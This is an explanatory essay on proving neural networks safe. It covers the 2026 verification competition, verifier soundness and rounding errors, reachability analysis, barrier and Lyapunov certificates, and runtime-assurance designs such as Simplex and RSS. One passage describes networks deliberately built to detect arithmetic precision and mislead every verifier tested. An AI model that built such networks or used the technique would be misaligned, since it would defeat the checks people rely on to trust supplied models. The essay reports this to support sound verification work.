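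One counterexample exposed an input where a network contradicted the original table. Simulations had also shown this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, which failed on 35 networks, required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. The engineers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable because they strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification.

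Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Some of the original runs took days or never finished. The annual competition turns the same 45 networks and ten properties into 186 problems and allows 116 seconds for each. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186.

### The 2026 competition

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) found that verifiers still either handled only small networks or gave only approximate bounds. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has measured progress every year since 2020.

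For the 2026 edition, eleven teams entered 13 verifiers, which the organisers ran on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one and scores nothing if it gives no answer. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 groups, called benchmarks, which count equally towards the final score. The 2025 main track had 16 benchmarks and the same winner (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

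| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Total settled | Answers scored as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1st) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck (2nd) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT (3rd) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (4th) | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, wrote much of it.

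The table includes SuperSimple because it is deliberately basic. The program searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds with adjustable slopes, but it never splits. It found most of the counterexamples that the leading programs found, but only about a quarter as many proofs. Some of the difference must come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but the lack of splitting probably accounts for much of it.

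The winner settled 94% of the instances. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and both leading verifiers settled all of them. Without that benchmark, the winner's share is 91%. The people who propose benchmarks also select the instances, and several removed those that were too easy. The percentage is therefore useful for comparing verifiers on this collection, but it does not estimate the chance of proving something about a given product.

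The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was the image classifier VGG-16. The winner proved all 18 VGG-16 properties, including some in which all 150,528 input values could vary. This partly answers the objection by Bensalem and colleagues that proofs limit either the size of the network or the number of inputs that may vary.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, though. On transformer image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, the winner settled only 123 of 200 instances. No verifier proved anything about three traffic-sign networks, while the winner found counterexamples in 36 of 45 instances. The regions can also be very small. The winner settled 99 of 100 instances in a benchmark for an indoor robot's camera, but the benchmark covers camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, and a moving robot's camera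 will surely shake more than that.

Developers can train a network to be both more robust and easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. Kaulen chose 60 instances for the competition, deliberately including hard ones, and the winner settled 38 of the 60.

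Of the six networks, the one with the highest proved robustness labels 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier also proved that the label stays the same under any change of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel. A wider version of the network labels 85.4% correctly, but the verifier proved robustness for only 60.3% and timed out on another 14.3%. The wider network could be the better one if all the unresolved cases turned out to be robust. The equivalent network trained to tolerate changes of 8 steps labels only 57.2% of images correctly, with robustness proved for 35.5%.

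### When the verifier itself is wrong

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false statement. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect. Agate gave 955, and its author blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The count includes missing and invalid counterexamples, so it does not show how many false proofs there were. The winner's only incorrect answer was on a benchmark built with counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

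A clean record is only limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and can detect a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples many inputs and searches near the extreme outputs. Its author describes its "proved" answers as high-confidence but unsound, yet the organisers accepted 204 of them and recorded only two incorrect answers of any kind.

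ACT placed tenth but reported proofs for all 200 instances on the small transformers, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had filtered out most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. The scores therefore cannot show whether ACT outperformed every other tool on this benchmark or whether some of its proofs are false.

One remedy is to use problems with known answers. The competition includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles, much as in Katz and colleagues' argument. Half of the puzzles are solvable. All 14 of SuperSimple's incorrect answers were on these 100 networks.

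Rounding creates a subtler problem because computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change a result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a number slightly above 0.6, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order in which a chip does its additions could therefore determine whether an output stays within a limit of 0.6.

The verifier's own calculations add to the risk. Reluplex uses rounded numbers because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It checks the accumulated error at intervals, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. A verifier can reduce this risk by rounding every bound in the safe direction.

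A proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds its calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) demonstrates this with networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every verifier tested. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, so the attack matters most when a buyer relies on a proof about a network that someone else supplied. For a network that wasn't built to mislead verifiers, a comfortable margin between the proved bound and the limit helps, such as the bound of 0.5 against the limit of 0.6 in our example.

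Another approach is to verify the code that implements the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of code, from single functions to whole networks, with known answers for testing such verification tools.

Rounding also complicates the competition's rules. The organisers now run each reported counterexample on a fixed reference system. If the network's output there falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise another verifier's proof.

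All of this would matter less if verifiers produced proofs that a separate program could check. Counterexamples can already be checked this way. For our small network, the proof consists of the split at x = 0 and the slope of 0.5 on the right-hand side, and a reader can check it in two lines. For a large network, the proof would be a long list of splits and bounds, but the checking program could still be short. We would then have to trust only the checker, so it would matter little whether a person or an AI agent wrote the verifier. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

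General-purpose proof assistants such as Lean, which mathematicians use to check their work, are not ready to handle proofs about neural networks. Daggitt (2026) warns in meeting slides that merely writing down a network may crash them. Even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters, and PyTorch, a common toolkit for building them, has more than 3,500 types of operation. Specialised checkers that only recompute bounds look more practical.

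### What an input-output proof leaves out

The ACAS Xu proofs cover one piece of advice at one instant. In flight, the aircraft turns, the distances and angles change, and the networks give new advice a moment later. Each piece of advice could satisfy its specification while the sequence alternated between left and right until the aircraft collided. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice prevents collisions. Answering that requires a proof about the closed loop, which includes a model of how the aircraft move.

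Engineers can write specifications for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A camera supplies only pixel values, so specifying "recognises a pedestrian" in the same way would require a mathematical description of every image that contains a pedestrian, in any clothes, posture and weather, including pedestrians half hidden behind a van. There is no agreed formal specification of this kind, and if there were, engineers would have little need to train a network for the task. The lack of one leaves a serious gap in the "relative verification" that Sifakis and Harel describe, where engineers assume that perception is correct and prove the rest.

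Verifiers instead prove substitute properties such as local robustness, which covers only small changes to one photograph. It does not cover a photograph of the same pedestrian a step to the left, and a network that misses the pedestrian in the original photograph can satisfy it by missing them in every slightly changed version too. The competition also includes a simplified object detector, for which the property is that at least one of its boxes still identifies the right object after small changes to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 instances, but a detector could satisfy the property while also reporting several objects that are not there.

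A more ambitious substitute uses another network to define the images. In one benchmark, a generator takes five numbers, including the distance to a vehicle ahead, and produces the view from a car. The verifier checks that a recognition network recovers roughly the right distance from every image in a region. This comes closer to a statement about the world, but it only covers images the generator can produce.

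Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, base the limits on a network's errors on what the larger system needs. Their network locates 23 points on a parked aeroplane, and other software uses the points to calculate the aeroplane's position and orientation. They set limits on the errors in position and orientation, then work out how much error they can allow in the points. They then add people or vehicles to the photographs and try to prove that the errors stay within the limits.

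Luo and Liu obtained proofs for 99.5% of the images when one object was added away from the aeroplane and the tolerance was 10 degrees in rotation and 4 to 20 metres in position. When they made the tolerance ten times stricter, the share fell to 10.3%, although 88.7% of the images passed a test on 100 random samples. They attribute the gap to loose bounds, so the true share probably lies between the two figures. The proofs cover only blends of the original photograph with up to four edited copies. These blends include a half-transparent truck where they placed it, but not a solid truck a metre further along.

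## Proofs about a controller and the world it acts on

A proof that ACAS Xu prevents collisions would need a model of how the aircraft move. Such a model represents a system's state as a list of numbers, such as position, speed and heading, and has an equation for how the state changes under each action.

Engineers have two main ways to prove properties of a closed loop. Reachability analysis calculates every state the system can enter over some period and checks that none is unsafe. A certificate is a function of the state whose properties, once checked, prove that the system is safe or stable. A certificate can cover unlimited time because it doesn't require calculating where the system goes, but engineers have to find one first.

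### Calculating everywhere the system can go

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests programs that verify closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four such programs and 12 test problems. In one problem, a car with a neural-network cruise control travels at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly slows down. The verification program has to prove that the gap stays above a safe minimum for five seconds.

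The program begins with the set of all starting states. It bounds the network's output over the whole set, much as in proofs about a network alone, and uses the equations of motion to find a set that contains every possible next state. Then it repeats the step from the new set. The controller acts only ten times a second, so the program must also enclose the states that the cars pass through between actions. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the cars are safe from every start in the original set for the period that the calculation covers.

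The exact sets usually have awkward curved shapes, so programs enclose them in simpler ones, such as boxes. The extra space grows from step to step. Suppose the true set is a square and each step turns it by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square is about 1.4 times as wide. The next box has to enclose a turned version of that whole box, including the corners the system can never reach. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. If only the extra space touches an obstacle, the proof fails even though the system would never have hit it.

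Better shapes and smaller starting sets reduce the error. In another ARCH-COMP problem, a simple car model must reach a goal within ten seconds from a starting square whose width is only about 1/200 of the distance to the goal.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe states. For each state x and time t, it calculates

V(x, t) = the lowest value of l between t and the final time T, under the worst possible errors and disturbances

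where l is the distance to the unsafe region, negative inside it. The system is safe from any state where V is positive. A computer finds V on a grid of states, starting at time T and stepping back. This avoids forcing the sets into boxes, although the answer is only as accurate as the grid.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compared this method with NNV 2.0, a popular program that encloses sets. They used both to compute the states from which a simulated rover might hit an obstacle. NNV's danger region was 1.86 times as large as theirs when predicting half a second ahead, and 3.17 times as large at 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took under half a minute on a graphics processor. They ran NNV with a single box at each step, so a finer setup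 might have narrowed the gap in size but taken longer.

They also tried random testing on a related rover problem. From each state on the grid, they simulated 10,000 journeys with random errors in the rover's estimate of its position. The tests missed many states from which the worst errors would cause a crash.

Most reachability proofs cover only a few seconds of simulated time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that a cruise control should be safe however long the trip is. A reachability proof can cover unlimited time if a newly computed set of reachable states lies entirely inside the earlier ones, because the system can then reach no new states. But enclosure errors often keep the computed sets growing even after the system itself has settled.

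### A barrier for a braking car

A barrier function is a certificate for safety. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions for a function h of the state:

- h is zero or more in every starting state.
- h is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever h is zero or more, dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

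The third condition limits how fast h may fall, and the limit shrinks to zero as h approaches zero. A system that starts with h at zero or more can therefore never reach negative values of h, where all the unsafe states are.

Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, with a gap of d and maximum braking of b = 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so let

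h = d − v²/(2b)

which is the gap that an emergency stop would leave. A collision means that d is below zero, which makes h negative too. The gap shrinks at rate v, and braking at u reduces the speed at rate u, so

dh/dt = −v + vu/b = −v(1 − u/b)

With full braking, u = b and h stays constant. The car can therefore always keep h ≥ 0 by braking fully once h reaches zero, and it will stop without hitting the obstacle.

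A car that waited for h to reach zero would have to brake at its full rate at every stop. The third condition, with α(h) = h, makes it brake earlier. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 50 metres, h is 10 and the condition becomes −20(1 − u/5) ≥ −10, so the car must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. At the same speed, it need not brake when the gap is 60 metres, but it must brake at 3.75 or more when the gap is 45 metres and at the full 5 when it is 40.

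In general the controller must satisfy u ≥ b(1 − h/v). This condition concerns a single instant, so a verifier can check it one state at a time without tracking the car's motion, and no error builds up from step to step.

### Certificates for settling down, and for chance

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target, such as a drone returning to a steady hover. It behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on proving such properties, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use these conditions for a system that moves in steps:

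- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(current state), for some κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.1, V falls below a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps. The conditions usually hold only near the target, so engineers pick a limit ρ and prove them for the states in a box where V is below ρ. They must also prove that the next state stays in the box. The system will then settle from any of those states, but it might still hit a wall on the way, so a moving machine usually needs a barrier as well.

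Some systems are random, because of gusts of wind or noisy sensors, and no function falls every time. A supermartingale is a function that does not rise on average:

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(current state)

where E means the expected value. If V is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most V at the start. To prove that a system will reach a goal, V must instead fall by at least a fixed amount on average at each step until it gets there.

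Imagine a robot k metres from a ledge. Each second it moves one metre away from the ledge with probability 0.8, or one metre towards it with probability 0.2. Let V = 0.25^k, which equals 1 at the ledge. Its expected next value is

0.8 × 0.25^(k+1) + 0.2 × 0.25^(k−1) = 0.25^k

so V stays level on average. From five metres away, the chance that the robot ever falls is therefore at most 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000, even if it runs forever.

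### Training a certificate and searching for its faults

The barrier for the car came from basic physics. For most systems nobody knows a suitable formula, so engineers train a neural network to serve as the certificate, often together with the controller. Henzinger and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which a learner trains both networks on sample states and a verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates one of the conditions. If the verifier finds one, that state is added to the training data and the networks are trained again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists or when time runs out.

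Suppose the learner proposes h = d − 1.5v for our car, which amounts to keeping a gap of 1.5 seconds. Then dh/dt = −v + 1.5u. At 20 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, h is zero, and keeping it from falling would take braking of 13.3 metres per second squared. The car can brake at only 5, so the verifier reports this state as a counterexample. With enough such counterexamples, the learner should arrive at a gap that grows with the square of the speed.

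The tutorial by Li and colleagues uses the verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition for proofs about networks alone. Engineers combine the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate into one function, then use the verifier to prove that this function has the required sign throughout a box of states. The verifier splits the box into pieces and can process tens of thousands at once. The tutorial's code examples have only one or two state variables.

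Training on counterexamples often needs a carefully chosen starting point and may never finish, and the resulting networks can be hard to verify. Li and colleagues recommend certified training, in which the program calculates a guaranteed worst case for each piece of the box and adjusts the networks to improve it. For a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, networks trained this way were five times faster to verify.

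### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, the action that led to the unsafe state may have come many steps earlier. A car, for example, may already be going too fast for any braking to prevent a crash. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the failed reachability calculation to find where the controller should have acted differently.

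Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the possible states into small cells and take one fixed action in each. It calculates the reachable states forward in time until it finds a set from which the controller's next action could be unsafe. It then looks for another action with a safe continuation, and if there is none, it goes back a step and tries again. It then combines the changes, alters only the cells concerned, and resumes the check.

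On a cruise control with two state variables, the method repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. With a smaller set of starting states, it took 163 seconds on average when it was given only the definition of a collision and did not learn from its failures. It took three seconds, making it about 50 times faster, when it was given the exact boundary beyond which braking is too late. That boundary comes from a formula in basic physics and is the line h = 0 from the braking example, with the speed measured relative to the car in front.

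Another controller steered a simulated car past two obstacles. It had no failures in 1,000 random trips, but the reachability calculation found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the proof succeeded. The random trips had almost never reached some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues do not know whether the changes fixed a rare fault or removed a false alarm caused by loose sets, but an engineer who wants a proof has to make the changes in either case.

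### Borrowing a proof from physics or medicine

Teuber and colleagues reuse safety results that people worked out for some tasks long before anyone trained a network. They start with a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state. For the cruise control, it allows full braking at any time, and gentler braking or acceleration only when the gap is large enough. Engineers prove the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. A verifier then proves that the network's action always lies within the envelope. The safety guarantee therefore holds for the network for unlimited time, and no single proof has to cover both the network's weights and the car's motion.

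The envelope has to allow for the delay between decisions. If the controller chooses an action ten times a second and our car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the car covers two metres between decisions. It may therefore coast only if h is at least 2.

Conditions with terms such as v²/(2b) are not linear, and most verifiers in 2024 handled only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a program to handle nonlinear ones. They applied it to a collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft to climb or descend, and proved the system safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others, they mapped the states that lead to collisions.

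General-purpose verifiers have since caught up, at least on small problems. In the 2026 competition reported by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of 50 nonlinear cruise-control problems and refuted the other 16. The runner-up proved 32 and refuted 17, so it must have refuted at least one problem that α,β-CROWN proved, perhaps because of the organisers' tolerance for rounding.

*Vancomycert* applies the same division of labour to a drug. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if there is too much of it in the blood, and fail to cure the infection if there is too little. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They needed to prove only one property of the network:

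c + m · f(c) ≤ C_safe

Here c is the current concentration, f(c) is the dose, m is the highest rise in concentration per unit of dose, and C_safe is the limit. The drug from each dose only declines after its peak. As long as the doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, every new dose adds at most m · f(c) to a level that is already falling. If the total was within the limit before the new dose, it stays within the limit afterward. Sirman and colleagues checked this argument for any number of doses in Rocq, a proof assistant, and checked the network's property with a verifier.

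The proof covers only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained theirs on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats patients. The theorem also counts only the controller's own doses, not any vancomycin already in the patient's blood at the start. This looks easy to fix, since the amount of that earlier drug also declines. A more serious problem is that the model assumes an oral drug. The gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so hospitals give it through a drip for severe infections.

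### Why the systems are so small

The main obstacle to proofs about a closed loop is that they have to cover every state the system might enter, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The networks in these studies are tiny, but size is a lesser obstacle, since verifiers can handle some far larger networks when the property concerns small changes to one photograph.

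| Study | System | State variables | Time covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Taxiing aircraft | 3 | 20 seconds | Up to 2 seconds |
| Lin and colleagues | Rover with its lights off | 3, plus time | 5 seconds | About 30 minutes |
| Kresse and colleagues | Cruise control, larger starting set | 2 | Unlimited | About 19 seconds, including repair |
| Kresse and colleagues | Spacecraft docking | 4 | Until docked | 15 to 65 minutes, including repair |

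Henzinger and colleagues explain the growth with a simple method that checks a certificate at evenly spaced points. If one variable needs 100 points, three need a million and six need a trillion. Suppose a driverless taxi tracks ten other road users, each with two coordinates, a speed and a heading. With the taxi's own four, that makes 44 variables, and the grid would need 10⁸⁸ points. Methods that subdivide the space only where necessary help a lot, but none of these studies handles a problem nearly as complex as driving on a city street.

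One way to reduce the computation is to check fewer states. The system visits only a small fraction of its possible states, so Henzinger and colleagues propose verifying a certificate during operation, only for the states shortly ahead. Another way is to leave most of the scene out of the model, as the cruise-control proofs do by modeling only one lane and one other car. This makes the computation manageable, but the proof does not apply when a cyclist pulls out from the side.

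### A correct proof about the wrong road

Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, but its barrier still assumes 5. At 20 metres per second and a gap of 40 metres, h is zero and the car brakes as hard as it can. It needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 40), or about 9 metres per second. The collision happens even though every step of the proof is correct, because the proof assumes stronger braking than the wet road allows.

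Starting earlier does not necessarily prevent a collision. From 50 metres, a car that immediately braked at 4 metres per second squared would stop just in time. But the condition requires only 2.5 at first, and a controller that brakes no harder than required uses too much of the distance. By the time the condition requires more braking than the road allows, the car needs about 33 metres to stop and has 29. It hits the obstacle at about 5 metres per second.

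Probabilistic models can fail in the same way. If the robot starts five metres from the ledge and moves towards it with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, its chance of falling rises from about one in 1,000 to about one in 70.

The error in the drug model would probably do less harm. Suppose the body absorbs the drug at a rate of 1 per hour and removes it at 0.1 per hour. If kidney damage halves the removal rate, each dose peaks about 10% higher than the model predicts. The controller measures the concentration before each dose, so the errors do not accumulate, and the total concentration exceeds the limit by at most about 10%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much safety margin the limit includes.

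Engineers can keep a proof valid by assuming the worst case. A barrier with b = 4 would be right for the wet road, and one with b = 2 would cover packed snow. But at 20 metres per second, the second barrier requires a gap of 100 metres even on a dry road. Other methods treat the unknown part as a disturbance with a known maximum. If V would shrink by a tenth at each step but gusts can add up to 0.2, the Lyapunov proof shows only that V settles to about 2 or less, not that it goes to zero. In each case, someone has to choose the bound without guidance from the proof.

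Camera input adds another unknown. Suppose the perception network always overstates the gap by ten metres. Even on a dry road with a proved controller, our car would hit the obstacle at almost 10 metres per second. It is difficult to establish a limit on the network's error, but if engineers know that it never exceeds ten metres, they can subtract ten metres from the measured gap and the proof holds again.

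Lin and colleagues faced this problem with an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A network estimates from each picture how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points, and a simple formula turns these estimates into steering. They measured the network's errors on test pictures from a flight simulator and asked how large the errors could get before the aircraft might leave the runway within 20 seconds. The proof succeeded for error limits that covered up to 99.68% of the measured errors. With limits that covered 99.7%, it failed for the original steering formula but succeeded for other settings of the same formula.

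The remaining 0.32% matters more than it may seem. If the camera took ten pictures a second and the errors were independent, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of the 200 pictures fell outside the limits. One bad estimate would rarely push the aircraft off the runway, but errors in successive pictures are not independent, because a shadow that misleads the network in one picture will probably mislead it in the next. The limits also come from simulated pictures, so anyone who wanted to rely on the proof at a real airport would first have to measure the errors there, in rain, at dusk and with a dirty lens.

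## Checking or overriding each action during operation

Proofs about a closed loop become impractical when the controller or its surroundings are complicated. Runtime assurance avoids part of this problem by not requiring a proof about the learned controller. Engineers instead prove something much simpler, such as that full braking will stop a car in time. They then add a mechanism that checks each action during operation and replaces it if necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions but has authority to carry them out only while the check allows it.

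One practical advantage of checking each action during operation is that the safety proof gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after every update. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes this point but adds that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

### A complex controller with a simple backup

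In the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method for solving inequalities), a complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A simple backup can take over, and a switching rule determines which of the two has control. The backup doesn't have to be able to complete the system's task. For example, a taxi's backup might only be able to brake, not take a passenger to their destination.

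The design depends on recoverable states, which are those from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is unrecoverable because it can't stop in time. With the braking of 5 metres per second squared used in earlier examples, it would need about 200 metres.

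Engineers need to prove only that the complex controller's commands stay within the machine's physical limits, and they can ensure this with a simple clamp on its output.

Designers have to prove more about the backup. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), the backup must keep the system in recoverable states whenever the system starts in one. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the barrier proof already shows this. The car is recoverable as long as the gap is at least its stopping distance, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second.

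The switching rule must hand over control before the complex controller can make the state unrecoverable. Switching at exactly 40 metres would be too late if the rule runs ten times a second and the car can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the car could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The rule must therefore trigger braking whenever the gap is less than about 43.2 metres.

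The rule must also finish its calculation on time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex system on a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The slowest one observed took 4.13 milliseconds, which was less than a tenth of the time between commands but almost 150 times the average, and the tests do not rule out a slower one.

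Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the complex controller. If it regains control as soon as the state is safe, it may drive straight back to the safety limit. Some systems therefore leave the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the car coming to a stop.

The main drawback of Simplex is unnecessary switching. Engineers rarely know the exact set of recoverable states, so they use a smaller set that they can prove is recoverable. The smaller this set is, the more often the backup interrupts a controller that was working safely. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by preparing several backups in advance and computing the safe region for the current conditions as the robot moves.

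Another option is to simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill. This means following one path instead of analysing every state, but the prediction becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of proving the backup safe in advance. The system keeps a plan that has passed the check and follows it if a new plan fails. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16 fighters from colliding, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

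### Correcting an action

A safety filter keeps the learned controller running and changes its action only as much as safety requires. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 50 metres, the barrier condition from the previous section requires braking of at least 2.5 metres per second squared. The filter passes on a network command of 3 unchanged and raises a command of 1 to 2.5. This gives passengers a gentler ride than a backup that can only brake fully.

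The filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the smallest change. Jäger and colleagues point out that for some systems the problem may have no solution, or the filter may not find one in time. Near the limit, small changes in the state can also switch the correction on and off rapidly. This chattering makes the motion jerky and wears out the machinery.

Blending the two controllers' commands gives smoother motion but is harder to prove safe. If the network steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into the tree.

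### How much distance to keep

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes an envelope for road traffic called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Any planner may drive the car as long as it follows a set of rules. The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

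Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a in that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car may travel before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car travels while braking as hard as it can. For a stationary obstacle, the last term is zero, and the formula becomes the switching calculation for the braking car.

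Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. If the gap falls below that, the rear car must start braking within half a second, at 5 metres per second squared or more.

The usual objection is that the rule assumes correct perception and reasonable behaviour by other drivers. As in the earlier braking example, a perception network that overestimates the gap by 10 metres can lead to a crash at about 10 metres per second. Even with perfect perception, the front car could hit a broken-down lorry and stop dead, decelerating much harder than 8 metres per second squared. The rear car, following at the minimum distance, would then hit it at almost 16 metres per second.

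Assuming that other cars can stop instantly would raise the minimum distance to about 54 metres. In heavy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long. RSS deals with this by guaranteeing only that the car will not cause a crash through its own driving decisions. Another driver can still hit it from behind. This may be a sensible way to assign blame, but passengers and regulators will also want to know how often the assumptions fail.

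Some researchers also apply the Simplex idea to perception. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), learned perception cooperates with safety-focused perception. The safety check should use a different method or sensor from the learned perception. For example, a laser scanner can detect a solid object ahead without identifying it.

### When the machine overrides the pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, told the student by radio to recover at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and again at 9,000. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according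 to Hobbs and colleagues' account of the incident.

TCAS advises a manoeuvre and relies on the pilot to fly it. Auto GCAS has decision authority, but only over one manoeuvre. In runtime assurance terms, the pilot is the complex controller that nobody has proved safe, and the automatic recovery is the simple backup.

The US Air Force began installing the system in its F-16s in 2014. By 2019, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and the total has grown since. A count of saves leaves out needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent. But individual cases can be strong evidence that the system prevented a crash, because a pilot who was unconscious could hardly have recovered the aircraft.

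The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If the system pulled up during a low pass that the pilot had under control, pilots would stop trusting it and might turn it off. It therefore waits until almost the last moment at which its manoeuvre can still work. It can wait longer than a person could because it needs no time to react.

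This success would be hard to repeat in a driverless taxi. The ground doesn't move, so Auto GCAS can use a stored terrain map instead of having to recognise what lies ahead. Pulling up is also nearly always a good response to an approaching hillside, whereas braking hard on a busy road can cause a crash as well as prevent one.

### Shields for systems with an element of chance

Simplex and RSS rely on worst-case limits, such as the hardest possible braking. If the worst case always includes a crash, however unlikely, engineers have to work with probabilities instead.

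The usual model is a Markov decision process. The system is always in one of a set of states, like positions in a board game. The controller chooses an action, and chance determines the next state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the system got there.

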